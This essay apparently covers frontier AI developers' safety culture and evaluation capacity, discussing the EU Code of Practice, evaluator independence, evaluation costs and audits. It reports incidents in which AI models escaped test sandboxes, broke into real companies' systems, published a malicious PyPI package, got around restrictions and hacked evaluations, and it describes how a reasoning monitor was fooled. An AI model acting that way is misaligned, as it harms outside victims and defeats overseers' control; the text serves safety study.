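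How much a developer loses by delaying a release depends partly on its competition. thezvi suggested that Anthropic could hold back its next top models because it was already ahead. A company in second place would lose more by doing the same.

People inside the companies feel this strain. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, wrote when he left that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He didn't specify why he was leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, so his remark is weak evidence about any particular launch.

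The main argument against a strong form of this norm is that delay also does harm. Patients and scientists wait longer for something useful, and a less careful rival may take the lead. Evaluators might also block too many launches, since they would be blamed for a disaster but not for lost benefits. However, the norm only requires that results can change a launch. An executive can still weigh the benefits, overrule the evaluators and write down why.

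The argument about rivals deserves more suspicion. It is sometimes correct, but every company can make it before every launch. If companies always accept it, test results will never affect whether they launch.

### Evaluators do not answer to the people who gain from the launch

Even honest people find it hard to judge work that their bonus depends on. An evaluator who reports to the head of product can produce a reassuring result without lying if she stops trying to elicit a dangerous ability while the model's score is still low. Nobody will find out that two more days of work would have doubled the score.

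The norm shows in who sets evaluators' pay and whether they can take a result to the board without asking the product team. Under Measure 8.1 of the Code, for example, executives who run research or products are responsible for managing the risks that their work creates. A different executive, who must not also be in charge of research or product development, supports and monitors that risk management, including the risk assessments. Smaller companies also need an executive to do this monitoring, but that executive may run research or product development too.

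Evaluators with a separate reporting line may still gain financially from a successful launch, because many employees of frontier companies hold shares. 凤凰网 reports that when David Robinson, a safety leader at OpenAI, resigned in autumn 2026 and publicly attacked the company's culture, one commenter wanted a rule requiring people who leave on grounds of conscience to disclose how much stock they hold and have cashed out. Stock holdings are also relevant for evaluators who stay.

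Companies can avoid part of the problem by bringing in outside evaluators. In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators aren't all independent in the same way. According to ITPro, Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish its findings. OpenAI had also promised the White House that it would accept independent assessments, so the agreements are weak evidence of what it would have done unprompted.

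The Code gives outside evaluators some protection. Signatories include any available reports from these evaluators in the Model Report and let them keep control over publishing their findings.

Separating testing too much from development also has drawbacks. The people who built a model often know best where it is weak. If testing belongs entirely to another department, engineers may stop thinking about safety and focus on getting past that department. It probably works better for the builders to run the everyday tests and an independent team to run the ones that decide whether a model is released. The Code allows this, since research and product executives remain responsible for the risks.

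### Anyone may raise a concern without penalty

Reason's reporting culture depends on this norm, because the person who knows that a test went wrong is often not the person in charge.

Where people believe that concerns are worth hearing, staff use the reporting channels, managers respond to what they report, and those who asked awkward questions still get promoted. An absence of reports is hard to interpret, because staff may have no concerns or may be afraid to raise them.

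The best-known cautionary example is OpenAI, which until 2024 required departing employees to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements to keep equity they had already earned. This equity often made up most of their pay. The practice became public because Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and shared details with Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox.

A less clear case followed in autumn 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. The company said its investigation had confirmed that they mishandled sensitive information and broke its policies. Joshua Achiam, who had left his post as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, accepted that safety researchers shouldn't have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets. But he objected, in remarks quoted by 凤凰网, that OpenAI had disclosed too little. In his view, whether such drastic action was fair depends on what kind of information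 the three had mishandled.

Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI enforced a reasonable rule or punished its critics. The effect on the remaining staff may be similar either way. Someone deciding whether to send a worrying log to a board member will think about the three people who were dismissed. A company could limit the damage by stating in advance which disclosures are safe and asking someone outside the chain of command to review such dismissals.

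This norm is difficult to apply because keeping some information secret protects the public. Test results can contain methods of attack, for instance. A company therefore can't let people disclose everything, but it can let them raise any concern as long as they have somewhere safe to take it. When senior managers are the problem, that place has to be outside the company.

European law didn't fully provide such a place when the Code came out in July 2025. The Code's drafting chairs warned that legal protections for whistleblowers were limited, and urged the AI Office to set up a dedicated channel for reports about AI. They wanted the channel to allow anonymous communication and clarify how trade secret rules apply.

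### What the Code counts as a healthy risk culture

In Measure 8.3 of the Code, the drafters give seven examples of indicators of a healthy risk culture, which the table below paraphrases.

| Indicator | Norm it mainly bears on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone, for example by explaining the safety framework to staff | None directly | What the framework demands |
| Staff can discuss and challenge decisions about risk | Raising concerns; welcoming bad results | Whether a challenge ever changes a decision |
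| Incentives and independence discourage excessive risk-taking and biased assessment | Independence of evaluators | How much independence is enough |
| Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels and understand the framework | Raising concerns | Whether staff act as they answer |
| Staff use internal channels, and the company acts on their reports | Raising concerns; welcoming bad results | What counts as an appropriate response |
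| The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year | Raising concerns | Whether workers trust the policy |
| Nobody retaliates against people who give authorities information about serious risks | Raising concerns | Whether the protection extends to people who go to the press |

Five of the seven are mainly about speaking up, and one is about independence. None covers the norm that a model counts as unsafe until someone has tested it, or the norm that test results can stop a release. Leaders who communicate well could support both norms, but only if the framework they communicate includes them.

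The drafters addressed these two ideas in the full risk assessment that signatories carry out before release. That may be enough when a result is clear, but the assessment of an unclear result still depends on what staff assume about the model. Heron's developer could meet all seven indicators, with reassuring survey answers, a busy reporting channel and an annual email about whistleblowing, and still treat the test before each launch as a formality.

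The indicators also differ a lot in how informative they are. An outsider can easily check that a company has published its whistleblower policy online, but publication is weak evidence of anything else. Whether managers act properly on internal reports matters far more and is much harder to see from outside. The drafters offer the indicators only as examples, so a signatory doesn't have to satisfy every one.

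### Whether releasing models makes them safer

OpenAI has long defended its belief in what it calls iterative deployment, which is in tension with the first norm. Under this approach, a company releases its systems, learns from how they fail and uses the lessons to make the next ones safer.

OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at all cognitive tasks, to arrive in a sudden jump. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems. If that is right, today's model is a reasonable guide to the next one, so what a company learns from real use will carry over. Releasing models also exposes threats that testers didn't think of and gives society time to adapt while the systems are still relatively weak. OpenAI concludes that on this view "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It concedes that lessons from earlier models aren't definitive, and that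 it may have to limit riskier models to trusted users.

OpenAI's experience with a long-running model in 2026 gives this argument some support. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so a company should combine testing with limited, monitored use and the ability to pause. It also found that after it improved the model's results on tests based on real failures, the model behaved more safely in use. This is good evidence that real use reveals things tests miss. But the users were OpenAI's own staff, under supervision, so the evidence supports a small trial much more than a release to millions of people.

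Robinson thinks this approach is no longer good enough. He spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft its safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He made his case in an October 2026 essay for *The Atlantic*, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

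Robinson grants that OpenAI has thrived by trial and error, and that his former colleagues work hard and try to make good choices. But he thinks companies now need "something much closer to perfection the first time" (Drudge Retort, *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*), because the stakes of each failure grow with the models' abilities. He traces the problem to a culture that starts with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise" (Mint, *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*).

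Robinson argues that new rules alone wouldn't fix that. People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* quotes his proposal that AI companies should run like nuclear power plants or busy airports. They would plan slowly and build in layers of redundancy, so that one person's inevitable mistake doesn't lead to disaster.

OpenAI replied that it was working with more external evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring, to catch bad behaviour earlier in training. According to Mint, it also said that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. OpenAI described what it does but did not answer Robinson's claim about how its people think. It did in effect concede that release and repair is not always enough, because a company that relied purely on that approach would have little reason to hold a model back.

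The two sides are partly talking about different harms. Iteration works well when a failure shows up quickly, does limited damage and is easy to reverse. For example, a developer can release a chatbot to a few thousand people and fix it if it insults customers or its filters block a nurse's ordinary questions about medicines. Requiring near-perfection before release would be far too strict here and would mostly delay a useful product.

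Iteration works badly when a single failure can cause irreversible harm. If a model helps someone make a pathogen, better safeguards in the next version come too late. A developer can't recall a model's weights once it has published them. Robinson puts an irreversible loss of control over AI in this category. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he thinks it would do much more harm than any single reactor meltdown.

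OpenAI doesn't really dispute that such harms need a different approach. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it promises to prepare in advance for severe risks that are "instantaneous or irremediable". Under the framework, a model that could amplify existing routes to severe harm must have adequate safeguards before release.

But the company's criteria also require a risk to be measurable, which lends some support to Robinson's argument. In the 2025 version, OpenAI tracked biological and chemical abilities, hacking and AI self-improvement, for which it had mature tests. It treated long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance in tests, self-replication and the undermining of safeguards only as areas for research. Those abilities are among the most relevant to a loss of control. OpenAI therefore applied weaker rules to some of the risks it was least able to measure, which is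 roughly the reverse of treating a model as unsafe until someone has tested it.

Slow harms fit neither argument well. OpenAI lists gradual shifts in social norms among the possible failures of AI. No test before release could measure an effect that takes years, so developers can only detect it by releasing the system and watching. But by the time the harm is visible, millions of people may depend on the product, and fixing it could be very hard.

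Even a limited trial can have irreversible effects. In one internal test, OpenAI's long-running model got around its restrictions and posted its solution to a machine-learning contest on a public website. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen and used the method. This did no obvious harm, but if the model had posted instructions for a weapon, they would have been just as hard to take back.

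Robinson's remedy has a weakness too. Nuclear power and aviation became careful partly through disasters, as Tom's Hardware points out, so these industries also learned by trial and error. They understand their machines better than AI companies understand theirs. Robinson says the field needs new science to ensure that more capable models make safe choices when nobody is looking. Without that science, careful planning probably can't get a much more capable model right the first time. His argument is therefore strongest as a case for not building such models yet, and he says the science should come first.

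OpenAI has since moved partly towards his position. By November 2026 it was training its frontier models without live internet access, behind several layers of containment. His complaint about its culture is harder to assess because it rests largely on one insider's judgement, though he was unusually well placed to make it. He has said he should have stayed and fought for a fundamental change in the company's thinking, but that the pace of work made this nearly impossible.

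## The staff, time, compute and tools that evaluation requires

Staff who share all five norms still need the resources to act on them. When resources are short, the evaluation usually goes ahead anyway and gives a wrong result, which tends to make the model look safer than it is. If the model fails at a dangerous task, an evaluator who is short of time, computing power or expertise can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or she didn't test it thoroughly enough.

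The EU's Code of Practice, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires signatories' management to oversee whether the people responsible for risk get enough staff, money, information and computing power for the risks involved (Measure 8.2). Under Measure 8.1, signatories assign that responsibility at every level of the company. Executives manage and monitor risk, a board committee oversees the whole process, and someone such as the head of internal audit checks for the board that the process works.

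Appendix 3.4 deals specifically with evaluation teams, in much more detail, and covers working time, which Measure 8.2 leaves out. A board could approve a generous budget under Measure 8.2 and still set a launch date that leaves evaluators no time to use it. Signatories have to describe in their Model Reports what access and resources their evaluators had, so the AI Office can at least question a reassuring result from a team that lacked them. A template safety framework from METR (2025) similarly has separate headings for qualified teams and adequate resources.

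### Expert staff and engineers

Appendix 3.4 of the Code requires an evaluation team to combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. A PhD, recognised publications or equivalent experience would indicate this, as would having designed a well-regarded evaluation method or worked for three years in a directly relevant field. Because some of these fields barely existed three years ago, the Code also accepts equivalent experience in neighbouring fields.

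Suppose Heron's biology team consists of four machine-learning engineers. They can turn textbooks into a thousand questions and grade the answers automatically, but they may not know which step of a laboratory protocol beginners usually fail at. Heron could get a high score for knowing facts found in any library, or a low score because the answer key is wrong. A virologist working alone would know what to ask, but might not be able to build the tools Heron needs to perform as well as it can. Estimates of a company's total safety headcount do little to reveal either problem, because many safety researchers never run an evaluation.

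Engineers also notice when a test is broken. The Code requires enough engineering support to inspect results and fix the bugs and refusals that make a model look weaker than it is. These problems are common. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a survey of published evaluation costs, describes the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs standard tests on many AI agents. On two of its science benchmarks, agents almost never finished a run without a failed tool call. On two others, faults in the test environment affected about 40% of runs.

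Errors can also inflate a model's score. In one customer-service benchmark, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents that seemed to have completed very long tasks but had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated. An engineer who looks only at the final scores will miss these problems, so somebody has to read the transcripts, the full records of what the model did.

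### Working time

The Code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most risks and methods. That has to cover designing or adapting the test, debugging it, running it and analysing the results. A new method may well need longer. When the period is too short, teams probably cut back on debugging and analysis first, because they can still report a score without them.

A company can shorten some of this by running many attempts in parallel, but that doesn't make a single long attempt any faster. In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI developed with METR, a model has to rebuild a whole program without seeing the original code. One attempt at one of the largest tasks took 19 days. Twenty business days is about 28 calendar days, so if that run crashed on day 12, there would not be enough time to repeat it.

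The Code allows a signatory acting in good faith to submit its full Model Report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim version without delay. The signatory still has to complete the full risk assessment before release.

### Compute

Language models read and write text in small chunks called tokens, and evaluators usually limit how many a model may use on each task. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and Irregular, a company that builds security tests for AI, studied the effect of raising this limit. In UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, models solved about 8% of the institute's hacking tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by roughly the same amount, so each further gain takes about twice as many extra tokens as the one before.

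A low token limit mainly hides a model's most impressive abilities, because the longest tasks run out of tokens first. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured the length of hacking tasks by the time a skilled person would need, and estimated the longest task each model could complete 80% of the time. For one recent model, the estimate was about 40 minutes with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and about 4 hours with 50 million. A company choosing safeguards needs the second figure, because a determined attacker can pay for the extra tokens. On two simulated networks, UK AISI found that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

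More compute doesn't always raise scores. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model's score levelled off within its usual token budget. Extra tokens seem most useful where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. It makes sense to test at several token limits and report the score at each. If the score is still rising at the highest limit, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

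The Code also requires a budget for re-runs and for thorough elicitation. Under Appendix 3.2, evaluators must be at least as skilled at elicitation as the people who might misuse the model, and must test it with the kinds of tools it will have in real use. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight companies' published reports with this standard. It records measures such as flexible token limits in hacking tests and five attempts per question in some weapons tests.

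### Information and model access

Evaluators need to know what data a model was trained on. If the test questions were in that data, a high score may reflect memory instead of ability. Epoch AI had this worry about MirrorCode, whose target programs are mostly open source. It screened for memorisation and found that models rebuilt several programs they didn't seem to have memorised, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out the problem. A company's own evaluators can search the training data if the company lets them. Appendix 3.4 lists relevant training data among the information they should get, along with the system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives), test sets and past results.

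Information about real use also makes tests more believable, which matters because a model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. In research from Anthropic's fellows programme, an AI tester's average realism score rose from 4.6% to 32.8% when it received system prompts, tool definitions and code from real deployments. However, the tested models' cheating rate didn't change significantly.

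Evaluators also need a version of the model with few or no safeguards. Suppose Heron refuses 60 of 200 hacking tasks and the script counts each refusal as a failure. Its score can't exceed 70%, however good it is at hacking. The Code therefore lists access to the version with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, to the model's written reasoning and internal workings. Outside evaluators often get less access than internal teams do.

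Access to a model without safeguards requires care, because a thief would most want that version and it can do more damage during testing.

### Isolated test environments

Appendix 3.4 doesn't mention isolated test environments, although hacking tests can be dangerous without them. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of a sealed environment and had reached Hugging Face's systems. Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing its own hacking tests. It found that its models had reached real systems without having to break out of anything.

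Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the model had to break into a fictional organisation's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which had built the test environments.

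One fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company's systems and obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python code. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. A research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into an unrelated company's application.

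In September, Anthropic added a fourth case, from January, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed any of the four until late July. The two victims Anthropic reached in July hadn't noticed either. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so someone watching would have had plenty of time to stop it.

Most of the missing precautions were simple. Anthropic thinks that it and Irregular could have checked every route to the internet before starting, watched the runs live and reviewed the logs more thoroughly. Its instructions to the models also set no limits on where they could look. Anthropic concluded in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, which nobody had checked properly.

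Anthropic had enough engineers and was willing to spend money on security. Earlier in the year it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. It later admitted that this work had not covered evaluations, especially those run in other companies' environments. A test range full of fictional companies evidently looked harmless, so it got less attention than systems that held customer data or model weights.

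The division of labour probably made the mistake easier to make. When one company supplies the model and another builds the environment, each can assume the other has sealed it. The broad responsibilities in Measure 8.1 don't solve this unless somebody also has the specific job of confirming, before each run, that the environment is sealed.

Anthropic now asks partners who test unreleased models for hacking ability with reduced safeguards to do several things:

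- Verify the isolation before every evaluation, and have the model itself try to escape under close supervision.
- Confirm that the task can be solved. A model whose target is offline tends to look for another way in, as happened in two of the incidents.
- State which systems are in scope, as an instruction. "You should not access the internet" still works if the environment turns out to be open, while "you do not have internet access" becomes false.
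- Monitor each run live, and end it if the model goes out of scope.

All of this means that a proper hacking evaluation now takes more staff time than it did. The failure also led Anthropic to pause outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, briefly pause its own tests, and search about 481 million transcripts for further cases.

Better isolation wouldn't have prevented every incident that summer. OpenAI's models got out of a sealed environment, and UK AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access in a separate test where the model took unauthorised actions. Anthropic also blames its models' recklessness, and wants them to behave well even when the other defences fail. But it believes its own four incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been closed as intended.

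### What a full evaluation would cost Heron's developer

An invented example shows how quickly costs multiply. A model called Heron attempts each of the 200 tasks in a hacking evaluation 10 times, using 2 million tokens per attempt, for a total of 4 billion. At $10 per million tokens, running the full evaluation once costs $40,000.

The team needs more than one pass because it wants to try three elicitation set-ups, for example a plain prompt, a prompt with hacking tools and a version of Heron with extra training. It runs each set-up twice to see how much the scores vary. These six passes cost $240,000, and repeating them for five checkpoints would bring the total to $1.2 million.

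The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale hacking; and harmful manipulation. If each evaluation cost the same, the total would be $4.8 million before salaries.

The timetable is a bigger problem. Suppose a full evaluation takes four weeks, in line with the Code's 20 business days, and a new checkpoint arrives every two weeks. Two evaluations will then overlap for each risk, which makes eight at once across all four risks. If each evaluation keeps three people busy, the company needs 24 evaluators. Even then, by the time the results for a checkpoint are ready, training has produced two more.

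Lighter interim tests solve most of this. Under Measure 1.2 of the Code, they don't have to meet the standards of Appendix 3. Heron's developer could test each of the first four checkpoints on 50 tasks, with two attempts per task and one set-up. At $20 per attempt, each checkpoint would cost $2,000 and might take a day or two. Including a full evaluation of the last checkpoint, the total cost for one risk would fall from $1.2 million to $248,000. At most four full evaluations would run at once instead of eight, unless an interim test gives a worrying result.

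However, a light test misses more. If Heron has a 10% chance of solving a particular task on each attempt, it has about a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰), but only a 19% chance in two. A broad ability is easier to detect. If ten of the 50 tasks are like this, Heron has an 88% chance of solving at least one of them with two attempts at each. Light tests are therefore fairly good at detecting general improvement but bad at detecting a narrow new skill.

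The company can compensate by setting a low threshold for alarm, such as a single success on any expert-level task. Under the Code, signatories should test more deeply when an interim result warrants it. A false alarm would cost Heron's developer another $240,000 and add four weeks of work, which is still much less than evaluating every checkpoint in full would require.

### How the example compares with published costs

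Published evaluation costs vary widely, mostly because the tasks do. Running an agent about 1,000 times on *Risky-Bench* (2026), a safety test for AI agents that help with everyday tasks, costs an estimated $50 to $500. A single pass of PaperBench, in which an agent has to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, costs about $9,500, according to Hugging Face. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the cost of a long simulated attack on a company network.

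| Evaluation | Published cost | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| *Risky-Bench* | $50 to $500 for about 1,000 runs | $0.05 to $0.50 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard (Hugging Face) | About $40,000 for 21,730 runs | About $2 |
| Hacking tasks, 50-million-token limit (UK AISI) | Average per run | About $10, at most $60 |
| Heron (invented) | $40,000 for 2,000 attempts | $20 |
| Simulated network attack, 100 million tokens (UK AISI) | Cost of one run with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | About $85 |
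| PaperBench (Hugging Face) | About $9,500 for 20 papers | About $475 |
| One of the largest MirrorCode tasks (Epoch AI) | Cost of one run | $2,600 |

Heron's $20 per attempt is in the middle of this range because the example combines a high price per token with a low token limit. Heron pays $10 per million tokens, while UK AISI's network attack cost about $0.85 per million. Heron's limit of 2 million tokens is too low for a serious hacking test, given what UK AISI found. At the institute's average of $10 per run with a limit of 50 million tokens, one pass through Heron's tasks would cost about $20,000. The example therefore probably overstates the bill by a factor of two and understates how much compute the model needs.

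Repeating evaluations is expensive. Hugging Face estimates that running the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's tests eight times, to get statistically credible results, would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. Spending more on a single run doesn't reliably improve accuracy. On one web-browsing benchmark, an agent that cost $1,577 to run got 40% of the tasks right, while one that cost $171 got 42%.

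Researchers can shorten benchmarks made of simple questions enough to cut compute by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank models in nearly the same order. For agents, the best known method cuts compute by a factor of 2 to 3.5 by keeping only tasks that past agents solved 30% to 70% of the time. Neither approach is ideal for safety. A company testing whether Heron can do something dangerous doesn't need its rank, and the method for agents drops the hardest tasks, where a new dangerous ability would show up first.

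Hugging Face argues that these costs already exclude many academics, journalists and government institutes from testing the best agents. Frontier developers can afford them. Hugging Face puts the cost of training a frontier model at $50 million to $100 million, so evaluating every Heron checkpoint in full would add roughly 5% to 10% to that cost, and the lighter schedule would add 1% to 2%. Expert staff and calendar time are probably harder to find, and a developer can't buy either at short notice.

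### What automation changes

AI systems can already do much of an evaluation team's work. Anthropic's open-source tool Petri takes a short instruction, such as to look for deception, and an AI auditor then invents a scenario and converses with the model being tested. AI judges score the transcripts and pass the most worrying ones to people. The first version tested 14 models with 111 instructions. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and made the tests harder for models to recognise. Running tests at scale has also become easier, and METR has released Hawk, its cloud platform for this.

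AI can also look for defects in the tests. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) compared an automated audit of a biology benchmark with 24 defects that experts had found. The audit had found 17 to 20 of them exactly, and 23 or 24 at least in part, depending on which AI model judged the matches. That would have saved the experts a lot of work, though they would still need to check whether any other defects it reported were real.

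Using an AI judge to choose which transcripts people read saves the most time. Heron's full hacking evaluation produces 12,000 transcripts (2,000 attempts in each of six passes). At 15 minutes each, a person would need 3,000 hours, or about 75 working weeks, to read them all. If an AI judge reads them first and flags 5%, a person can read those 600 in 150 hours, or just under four weeks.

The company then has to trust the judge about the other 11,400. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of whether AI agents recognise and avoid risky actions, AI judges agreed with human labels 76.5% of the time, nearly as often as the human annotators agreed with one another (about 77%). When all five judges agreed, they matched the human label in 97.7% of cases. A company could accept unanimous verdicts and send the split ones to people, as long as there aren't too many to handle.

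Unanimous judges can still share a bias. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) cites large evaluations in which judges gave almost the same answers when asked twice but were systematically biased. Known biases include favouring longer answers and the judge's own work, so Heron shouldn't be the only judge of Heron. Checking that a judge is consistent isn't enough, so somebody also has to compare its verdicts with careful human ones.

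Heron's evaluators could do this by reading 300 randomly chosen unflagged transcripts, which takes 75 hours. If they find no problems, the true rate is probably below 1%, which still allows for more than 100 bad transcripts among the 11,400. A sample of this size may be enough to estimate how often Heron is rude to users, but not to rule out a single break-in at a real company.

Anthropic's search for its own incidents shows how automated review can fail. The AI agent used in the first search missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff found these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, and they included the fourth incident. The company also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning afterward. They would have caught the other main incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the monitor concluded from the model's reasoning that the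 environment was a simulation. An evaluator can reduce this risk by giving the monitor independent evidence, such as network logs.

People also have to decide what a result means. An AI judge can score Heron at 30% on the expert tasks, but someone who knows how real attacks work has to determine whether Heron would help a criminal who already has good tools.

Human review also fails when reviewers have too much work. In spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious ones, a person had to rule on each flag, and staff began to fall behind in fixing the problems. In some cases reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use. Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month, found problems in more than 10% of those in use, and has since been tightening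 the criteria for dismissing a flag.

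## What assessors with inside access can establish

A company's public documents rarely show how many days evaluators had or what people said at the launch meeting. An assessor who can read a company's records and talk to its staff can check both. Nuclear assessors have done this for about thirty years. Leading AI companies only began to embed outside evaluators in autumn 2026, mainly to study their models rather than their culture.

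### How the IAEA assesses a nuclear site

The IAEA offers a service called SCART, in which a visiting team reviews an organisation's safety culture. It also teaches plants to assess themselves. The IAEA's *Performing Safety Culture Self-assessments* recommends document reviews, observations, interviews, focus groups and questionnaires, with staff at every level taking part. At a nuclear plant, that could mean the following:

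1. Assessors read the plant's policies, procedures and incident records, which show the official rules and some of what has gone wrong.
2. They watch people at work, for example during a shift handover, and note whether anyone skips a step or questions an instruction.
3. They interview managers, engineers and maintenance workers separately, then bring colleagues together in focus groups, where people can correct one another's accounts.
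4. They give a questionnaire to a much larger group, to find out whether a view they heard in three interviews is common.
5. They go back over past decisions. If the plant postponed a repair last year, they find out who objected, what reason managers gave and whether the repair ever happened.

Looking at past decisions may be the most informative step, since it follows Schein's advice to compare what an organisation does with what it says it values. It combines documents with interviews, so it isn't a separate method on the IAEA's list.

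Assessors can also use each method to check the others. Suppose 90% of staff agree in the questionnaire that anyone may stop an unsafe job, but nobody interviewed can remember anyone doing so. The plant may be so well run that nobody has needed to, or workers may doubt that they could. The assessors can then search the incident records for a job that someone should have stopped.

None of this produces a precise measurement. The IAEA's *ASCOT Guidelines* (1994), an early handbook for such reviews, warned against underestimating their difficulty, because much of what reviewers look for lies "below the surface".

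### Which steps carry over to an AI developer

Documents and past decisions carry over best. Software companies automatically record messages, code changes, processor use and more, so an assessor could reconstruct Heron's launch almost hour by hour. Questionnaires also carry over easily.

Observation is harder because much of the work at Heron's developer happens in chat channels and code reviews. An observer in a control room can see most of the work, but one who only sat in on the developer's meetings would miss a great deal. Reading the internal chat is probably the nearest equivalent to standing in the control room. None of the evaluators that OpenAI announced in November 2026 can read its internal chat, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, in Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

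AI assessors also lack a detailed standard to judge a company against. Assessors from the American nuclear regulator, the NRC, look for evidence of each item on a published list of safety culture traits. An assessor at Heron's developer could use the EU Code's short list of risk-culture indicators, or the company's own safety framework. But the framework would only let her check whether the company keeps its promises, and the company can choose to promise very little.

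### Proposals to require inside evidence

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work among the staff at some banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that the company has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

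These pledges leave companies a lot of room to choose the evaluators and the terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes stricter audits that examine the whole company, including its internal use of models, its security and how it makes decisions about safety. Auditors would interview staff and see compute allocation and governance records as well as the models. Governments could encourage this by requiring audits of the AI systems they buy, especially for health and defence.

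Several of the paper's contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already assess AI companies and would probably gain influence if audits became standard. That's a reason for some caution about the proposal, but people who have tried to assess these companies also know best what they couldn't see.

The paper sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify.

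| Level | What the auditor examines | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Much of the information that the company supplies | Yes, as the best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and risks across the company | Less of what the company states | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
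| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Fewer assumptions than at AAL-2 | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | The same range, in enough depth to rule out significant deception | Very little | Not yet |

Suppose an auditor wants to verify Heron's hacking score. At AAL-1, she might check that the test log supports the score but assume the log is complete. At AAL-2, she might also compare the log with the company's compute records and question the engineers who ran the test. At AAL-4, she could establish that nobody had hidden a second set of results. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 for the companies closest to the state of the art. They want those companies to start piloting AAL-3 and AAL-4 now, so that the methods exist when somebody needs them.

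### Records that test capacity and culture

Suppose Heron's system card states that evaluators completed the hacking test before release, and an auditor asks for the records behind that sentence. Three kinds mainly test capacity:

- Compute allocation. The evaluation team had its processors for nine of the 20 planned days, then lost them to a training run.
- Staffing. One of the three people on the test moved to the product team in the second week, and nobody replaced her.
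- Test logs. Only 7,000 of the 12,000 planned attempts finished before the launch meeting, and nobody opened the transcripts of the 400 that crashed.

A company would find it hard to fake all this afterwards, because a different system recorded each part and the numbers have to match. But the records don't show why it happened. The training run might have been an emergency, or managers might routinely take processors from evaluators because they regard the test as a formality.

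To find out, the auditor needs evidence about culture. The minutes of the launch meeting show that the head of evaluation asked for two more weeks and an executive refused. The refusal may have been justified, so the auditor should check whether the executive wrote down a reason, whether that reason answered the objection, and whether anyone finished the test after launch. She should also compare several launches. If executives overruled every request for more time in the past year, evaluators' objections probably have little influence on launch decisions.

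A record with no overruled objections is as ambiguous as an absence of reports, and confidential interviews are the best way to interpret it. "When did you last ask for more time, and what happened?" is a better question than "Do you feel able to raise concerns?", because the auditor can check the answer against the records.

People who expect a regulator or an opposing lawyer to read their meeting minutes will write less down, so a company under pressure may produce blander minutes without changing how it makes decisions.

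### A taxonomy of access for evaluators

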